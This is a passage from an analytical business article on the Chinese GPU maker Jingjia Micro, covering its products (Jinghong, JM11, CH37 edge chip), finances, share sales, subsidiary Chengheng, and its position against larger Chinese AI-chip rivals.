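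The loans also lend some credibility to an older announcement. On 30 July 2023 the Wuxi High-Tech District said it had reached an initial agreement with Jingjia on a GPU project there, according to JW Insights' *SCMP*, a news item based on a South China Morning Post report. The district did not disclose the size of the investment, but the expected output was 5 billion yuan a year, more than four times Jingjia's total revenue in 2022 and about nineteen times its chip revenue. The agreement probably led to Jinzhiyuan's work. Nothing Jingjia has reported since is close to 5 billion yuan.

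### The Jinghong module

In March 2024 Jingjia announced that it had developed Jinghong (景宏), a series of computing modules and complete machines for training and running AI models and for scientific computing. It said the series supported four number formats: INT8, FP16, FP32 and FP64. The digits give the number of bits, and the letters distinguish integers from floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part and cover a much wider range. Developers often run finished models in INT8 to save memory and time. They train mostly in 16-bit formats, with some steps in FP32, while weather and physics simulations often need FP64. The modules could work together through a new link between cards and were compatible with the main AI software frameworks.

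A list of formats shows what kinds of calculation a chip can do, but not how fast it does them. Many GPUs support FP64 at a small fraction of their FP32 speed. Jingjia did not give a peak rate, the size or speed of the memory, the speed of the links, the manufacturing process or a price. These omissions matter to a buyer because memory speed, for example, limits how fast a chip can run a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in FP16, and the processor normally has to read all of it to write each word or part of a word. With memory as fast as the JM9's, at 128 gigabytes a second, it could write at most nine words or parts of words a second for one user. At 2,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of an A100's memory, the limit would be over 140.

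Jingjia also did not name the processor inside Jinghong. It called Jinghong a series of modules and machines, never a chip, and the annual report's table of graphics chips has no entry for a Jinghong chip. A single JM9 would be nearly useless for training, so the module may contain several Jingjia chips, an unannounced Jingjia chip, or another company's processor. Later in 2024, Jingjia told investors that Chinese GPUs could handle routine graphics but still had a long way to go in AI computing, Laoyaoba reported. The company added that it might buy another company to get the technology it needed, and in 2025 it bought Chengheng Micro, which designs edge AI chips.

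At the end of 2025 Jinghong was at the stage of "promotion and application". Jingjia could count its sales under chips, which brought in a total of 135 million yuan in 2024 and 131 million in 2025, or under "other" products, which brought in 25 million and 13 million. Some modules could also be in the military equipment figures, since signal processing is among the listed uses. But chip revenue fell by 3% in 2025, when Chinese demand for AI hardware was very strong and a successful AI product should have raised it noticeably.

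### Share prices, sellers and sales

Jingjia's shares rose by as much as 19.3% on the morning of 1 June 2023 on news of its planned share placement, and closed 10.7% higher at 106.68 yuan (Tang, 2023, *China's Jingjia Micro Surges on Plan to Raise USD591 Million*). Large placements often lower a company's share price because they reduce existing shareholders' stakes. With about 455 million shares in existence, the day's gain added about 4.7 billion yuan to Jingjia's market value, more than the company planned to raise. ChatGPT had been released six months earlier, and investors were looking for a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia.

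Jingjia's chip revenue from 2023 through 2025 totaled about 367 million yuan, less than a twelfth of that one day's gain. The investors were paying for GPUs that are not due until 2028, so these sales are not evidence that they were wrong. But the share price had already fallen. Buyers in the placement paid 44% less than the June 2023 closing price. The rules capped the discount at 20%, so the shares must have averaged under 75 yuan in the weeks before the sale.

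Jingjia presented Jinghong as a finished product that it would soon bring to market, and the announcement lifted its shares by 12.8% in a day. At the later placement price, a rise of that size would add about 3.5 billion yuan to the company's market value, or thirteen times its chip revenue for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Several of the people and institutions closest to the company sold shares in these years. In July 2021 the Chinese press reported that Zeng Wanhui and Yu Lili had already sold shares for 680 million yuan and planned to sell more. Between March 2023 and the end of 2025 the couple kept all their directly held shares, but Hu Yahua, another co-founder, reduced his holding by a third. By the end of 2025 Rao held exactly as many shares as he had bought in the placement, so his holding had fallen by the 9.7 million he owned before it. He may have replaced his old shares with new ones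 bought at a discount, in which case his 700 million yuan investment showed less confidence in the company than it appears to.

The national chip fund cut its holding by 29% over the same period. It ended 2025 with 26,130,861 shares, 100 short of 5% of the company. Chinese rules require shareholders with 5% or more to announce their market sales in advance, while smaller shareholders generally have more freedom to sell without notice.

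In July 2024 Jingjia promised 436 key employees the right to buy 937,184 shares at 55.52 yuan each if the company met performance targets. It missed the targets for both 2024 and 2025 and cancelled the entire award.

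## Edge AI chips, losses and larger rivals, 2025 to 2026

Jingjia released two products in this period, the JM11 graphics processor and an edge AI chip from Chengheng Micro (诚恒微), a young Wuxi company it took over in 2025. There is little sign that either had earned much by late 2026. Military displays and radars lifted Jingjia's revenue, but research costs kept it unprofitable. Meanwhile, four Chinese GPU companies that together sold less than Jingjia in 2022 moved far ahead of it.

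### The JM11

On 3 December 2024, Jingjia Micro announced that the JM11 had completed tape-out and packaging. Preliminary tests had found no faults, but the company had not finished testing and was not yet producing the chip in volume or selling it. A year later, the company was delivering the chip in small batches.

The JM11's main new feature is hardware virtualisation, which lets a server divide a graphics card into virtual GPUs. Many offices keep their employees' desktops on a server and give each person only a screen and a keyboard, and virtual GPUs let many of these desktops share one card. *JM11 GPU产品介绍与编程培训*, a set of training slides from the chip subsidiary Jingmei (景美), gives specifications for the first card, the JM1100, that look odd beside those of the first JM9.

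| | First JM9 chip (2021) | JM1100 card |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 1.5 TFLOPS | 1.3 TFLOPS |
| Pixels per second | 32 billion | 38.4 billion |
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| General calculation standard | OpenCL 2.0 | OpenCL 3.0 |

The newer card is 13% slower at arithmetic, although Jingjia Micro describes the JM11's performance as much better than the previous generation's. Faster models may follow in the series, or the company may mean drawing speed and memory, which matter more for shared desktops. It says one server with JM11 chips can run 32 desktops at once. If one card ran all 32, each desktop would get 1.2 billion pixels a second, about ten times what a 1,920 by 1,080 screen needs, but only half a gigabyte of memory and 0.04 TFLOPS. That is plenty for documents and video but very little for 3D design.

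The slides also show that the driver still needs a lot of work. One common fault they list is that a driver built for Linux kernel 5.10 will not install on version 5.4. The driver uses Mesa, a free graphics library maintained by programmers around the world, and the OpenCL software that comes with it. Using Mesa is a sensible way to save years of work, but it is hard to reconcile with the annual report's statement that Jingjia developed everything itself, including the drivers.

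The best evidence of real use is a power company's dispatch system in a city in Guangxi, in southern China, which runs 32 virtual GPUs on JM11 hardware. Most other evidence concerns compatibility. In September 2026, Jingjia Micro told investors that the JM11 worked with the main Chinese processors and operating systems. With software from the mapping company SuperMap, the JM11 cut the load on the main processor by 80% in graphics work. Any working GPU should take a large load off the main processor, so the figure does not show how the JM11 compares with other cards. The company also had cooperation agreements with at least six software and systems firms. It had just adapted both the JM9 and the JM11 to a new version of the openKylin operating system, according to 第一财经's *景嘉微：JM9、JM11系列GPU已完成与openKylin3.0的全面适配与深度调优* (2026). It did not say how many JM11 chips it had sold, and its chip revenue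 fell slightly in 2025, the JM11's first year on the market.

### An edge chip from Wuxi

Jingjia's subsidiary Chengheng launched the CH37 series in Wuxi on 13 August 2026. It is for machines that have to interpret sensor data without waiting for a data centre, such as robots, inspection drones and factory cameras. The chip measures 7.29 square centimetres and weighs 7.7 grams. Chengheng demonstrated it in a robot that followed spoken or written instructions to pick up and sort objects, and in a system that combined images from four wide-angle cameras into one all-round view.

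The first model, the CH3715, puts several kinds of processor on one chip. Chengheng's chief executive, Chu Libin, explained the choice in *NPU不够，诚恒微为什么还给端侧AI芯片加了GPGPU？*, an article on the technology news site 雷峰网. His customers in machine vision and radar had been combining two or three chips, which takes up space and power and adds delay whenever data moves between them.

A drone that inspects power lines would use nearly all of the chip's processors. Two image signal processors clean up the raw images from the cameras, which may include an infrared one. The neural processing unit (NPU) runs the network that looks for a cracked insulator. It mostly multiplies tables of low-precision numbers, which makes it fast and efficient but hard to use for anything else. The general-purpose GPU (GPGPU) handles parallel calculations that need more precision, such as locating the insulator in space. It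 reaches 1 TFLOPS in FP32 and, according to the maker, is compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software. The CPU's eight main cores run the operating system and distribute the work, while two smaller cores handle control tasks that must finish on time. The chip also has signal processors and a dedicated circuit for Fourier transforms, which split a radar echo into frequencies that software can use to calculate distance and speed. A separate GPU draws any images that a person needs to see.

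The GPGPU and the graphics GPU together reach about 1.36 TFLOPS, slightly more than the JM1100, a full graphics card. Jingjia acquired a design team that could fit this much computing power into part of a chip.

### What 64 TOPS means

Jingjia advertises a peak of 64 TOPS at INT8 for the CH37 series, or 64 trillion operations a second on eight-bit integers. But the CH3715's NPU reaches 48 TOPS, from six cores at 8 TOPS each. The higher figure may belong to a model with eight cores, or it may include the chip's other processing units.

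Even 48 TOPS is a lot for a camera. A mid-sized network might need 80 billion operations to find the objects in one picture, so the NPU could process 600 pictures a second at its peak. Four cameras at 30 pictures a second would use a fifth of that.

Zhenwu M890, an AI accelerator that Alibaba designed for data centres, has a peak of 600 TFLOPS in FP16. The CH3715's NPU manages 24 trillion operations a second in the same format, a twenty-fifth as many. The CH37's higher figure of 64 trillion is for 8-bit numbers, so it can't be compared directly with the M890's. The M890 also has 144 GB of memory, enough for a language model with 70 billion parameters in FP16. Its score under the US chip rules would be 9,600, twice the 2022 limit, while the CH37's would be 512. Chengheng can therefore stay far below the American thresholds and still have a competitive product.

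The maker's efficiency claims are much weaker. Lin Cangsong, the chief technology officer, said at the launch that putting the vision modules on one chip could raise data throughput by more than 50%, cut power consumption by 30% and shrink the finished device by 40%. The published figures omit the multi-chip system he compared it with, the task and the power in watts. 雷峰网 noted that they still needed to be confirmed in real applications. Chu wants the next chip to have more memory bandwidth, be smaller and cost about half as much, which suggests that the CH3715 is expensive to make and that its memory is too slow for the language models robot makers now want to run.

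Jingjia's annual report, published in April 2026, already described the CH37 as in small-batch production. On 28 October, however, Jingjia told investors that it was only beginning to deliver small batches, according to 东方财富网's *景嘉微：控股子公司CH37系列产品开始进入小批量交付阶段* (2026). Chengheng's revenue for all of 2025 was 2.1 million yuan.

### Control with 28.71% of the shares

Jingjia paid 220 million yuan for 34.65% of Chengheng in 2025. Other shareholders agreed to vote with it, which gave it control with 66.93% of the votes. By the end of the year, new investors had diluted its stake to 33.59% and its share of the votes to 64.89%.

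On 13 October 2026, Jingjia announced that five more investors would invest up to 170 million yuan in Chengheng, and that it would not buy any of the new shares, as reported in 东方财富网's *景嘉微：控股子公司诚恒微拟增资扩股引入五名战略投资者 增资合计不超过1.7亿元* (2026). The deal reduces Jingjia's stake to 28.71%. If its allies' holdings shrink in the same proportion, Jingjia and its allies will still have about 55% of the votes. Jingjia now relies on its allies for control, and could lose its majority if one of the larger ones left the agreement.

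The price is encouraging for Jingjia. The 2025 purchase valued Chengheng at 635 million yuan. If the new investors pay the full 170 million yuan for the 14.5% stake implied by the dilution, that values the company at nearly 1.2 billion yuan.

Jingjia controls Chengheng, so its accounts include all of Chengheng's revenue and costs. Jingjia assigns most of Chengheng's loss to the other shareholders, so only about a third counted toward its own reported net loss in early 2026. The small shareholding may also help Chengheng avoid US sanctions. In September 2025 the US government extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended the rule that November. Jingjia's stake is well below that threshold.

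### More revenue, larger losses

Revenue rose 54% in 2025, to 720 million yuan, but almost none of the growth had to do with AI or with selling GPUs.

| Product | 2024, million yuan | 2025, million yuan | Change | Gross margin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics display products | 245.0 | 450.5 | +84% | 57% |
| Small radars | 60.7 | 126.4 | +108% | 35% |
| Chips | 135.2 | 130.6 | −3% | 25% |
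| Other | 25.5 | 12.6 | −50% | 64% |
| Total | 466.3 | 720.1 | +54% | 47% |

Jingjia's gross profit in 2025 was 341 million yuan, of which chips contributed 32 million. It spent more than that total on research alone, 428 million yuan, and its net loss was 165 million, almost the same as in 2024. Customers were also slow to pay. They owed Jingjia 636 million yuan at the end of the year, and it set aside 63 million during the year for bills and other debts that it might never collect.

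Chengheng lost 210 million yuan in 2025, but Jingjia included the company in its accounts only from the fourth quarter. In that quarter the group's research spending rose to 196 million yuan, from an average of 77 million in the previous three quarters.

In the first half of 2026, Jingjia's revenue rose 73% to 334 million yuan, and its net loss grew to 108 million from 88 million a year earlier. 国泰海通证券 (2026), the bank that sponsored Jingjia's 2024 share sale, attributed the higher revenue to progress on projects and the loss to research and the newly included subsidiary. Jingjia had given a similar explanation for its 2025 revenue growth, which was driven by finished military projects, so chips were probably not the main cause in 2026 either.

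Jingjia Micro lost 185 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. IT之家's headline, *景嘉微 2026 年前三季度归母净亏损 1.85 亿元，同比由盈转亏* (2026), wrongly called this a swing from profit to loss. The company had already lost 72.5 million yuan in the same months of 2025. The mistake probably comes from the third-quarter results, which went from a profit of 15 million yuan in 2025 to a loss of about 77 million in 2026.

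Chengheng may explain around half of the 112 million yuan increase in the nine-month loss. If it kept losing money at its 2025 rate, Jingjia's share for the nine months would be about 53 million yuan. The group held 3.5 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, enough to cover such losses for years, though it raised most of that money to develop GPUs.

### The four rivals

Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX all design GPUs for AI, and all went public within about five weeks of one another.

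| Company | Founded | Main products | US Entity List | Stock market listing | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingjia | 2006 | Military displays, office GPUs | December 2021 | Shenzhen, 2016 | Revenue 334 million yuan, loss |
| Iluvatar | 2015 | AI training and inference GPUs | Not when it went public | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Revenue 946 million yuan, profit |
| Biren | 2019 | AI GPUs for data centres | October 2023 | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Probably a smaller loss |
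| Moore Threads | 2020 | AI GPUs, gaming and office cards | October 2023 | Shanghai, December 2025 | Revenue 1,736 million yuan, probably a smaller loss |
| MetaX | 2020 | AI training and inference GPUs | Not when it went public | Shanghai, December 2025 | Profit |

第一财经 reported in August that MetaX and Iluvatar had become profitable, while two other GPU makers, presumably Moore Threads and Biren, had cut their losses.

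Jingjia's total revenue understates the gap with its larger rivals because it includes sales of cockpit boards and radars. Its chip revenue was 131 million yuan in all of 2025. Moore Threads' revenue was thirteen times as much in six months of 2026, and Iluvatar's was seven times as much. Both rivals' revenue includes cards and servers, which cost more than bare chips but are still GPU sales.

As recently as 2022, Jingjia sold 260 million yuan of chips, more than its four rivals' combined revenue of about 236 million. By 2024 the four had revenue of about 2.06 billion yuan, fifteen times Jingjia's chip revenue. They had built their businesses around AI accelerators before Chinese demand surged, while Jingjia was waiting for government offices to buy more graphics cards.

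Sanctions do not explain the difference well, because Moore Threads and Biren face the same restrictions as Jingjia on chips from foreign foundries, although theirs came later. Jingjia was not short of money either. It received 3.8 billion yuan a year before MetaX raised about 4.2 billion by going public. In September 2026, JD Cloud, the cloud business of a large Chinese retailer, was planning a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs, 第一财经 reported. Jingjia has no product on sale that could compete for such an order.

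### The case for graphics and edge chips

Jingjia is arguably in a different business from its four rivals. Three of them mainly sell chips for calculation. Only Moore Threads has sold graphics cards on any scale, and it has no comparable history in military aircraft, where a new supplier needs official approval for its boards. The 84% rise in display revenue shows that demand there is strong.

Jingjia's reported chip sales also leave out the GPUs inside its own boards. Its subsidiary Jingmei had revenue of 222 million yuan in 2025, 91 million more than the group reported from chips, and a profit of 59 million. Much of the difference probably came from chips Jingmei sold to its parent for military displays. Jingjia therefore profits from designing GPUs when it can put them into expensive equipment.

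Edge chips suit Jingjia's business better than data-centre chips. The company already sells small radars and display systems to customers who might want a chip that combines radar processing with image recognition. Chu told 雷峰网 that Chengheng had moved some customers' old signal-processing programs onto the CH3715 in one or two months. He also argued that the market for edge chips of 10 to 20 TOPS was crowded, which is a good reason to make more powerful ones. But larger companies can make them too, and Nvidia already sells edge modules with mature software.

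Chinese data-centre chips also face some American competition again. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, but excluded the faster Blackwell generation. The H200 has about 1.6 times the M890's peak FP16 rate and nearly the same amount of memory. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from relying on American chips, so the licences may not lead to many sales. Jingjia is on the Entity List, so the change does not help it buy these chips.

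### Forty times sales

A summary of a broker's report from July 2026 gave Jingjia's shares a target price of 72.48 yuan, at 40 times sales. The 1.81 yuan a share behind that target must be sales, although the summary described it as earnings. Jingjia has 522.6 million shares, according to 景嘉微's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要* (2026), so earnings of 1.81 yuan a share would be a profit of about 947 million yuan, more than its revenue in 2025.

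A 2026 revenue forecast of 947 million yuan for Jingjia is plausible. To reach it, the company would need 613 million in the second half, 16% more than in the second half of 2025. Iluvatar's revenue was almost exactly 947 million in the first six months of 2026.

Investors valued Jingjia less highly than the broker did. In September 2026 the company offered shares to 369 employees at 26.55 yuan each. Chinese rules normally allow a discount of up to half the recent price, which suggests that the shares were trading at around 53 yuan, below the 59.91 yuan that buyers paid in the 2024 placement. Even at 53 yuan, the company was worth nearly 28 billion yuan, or 38 times its 2025 revenue.

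The broker's target values Jingjia at 37.9 billion yuan. If the company eventually keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and investors pay 40 times earnings, which is generous for an established company, the shares would be worth eight times sales. Jingjia would then need about 4.7 billion yuan in annual revenue to justify the target. That is more than six times its 2025 revenue and close to the 5 billion yuan a year that Wuxi officials in 2023 expected from its GPU project.
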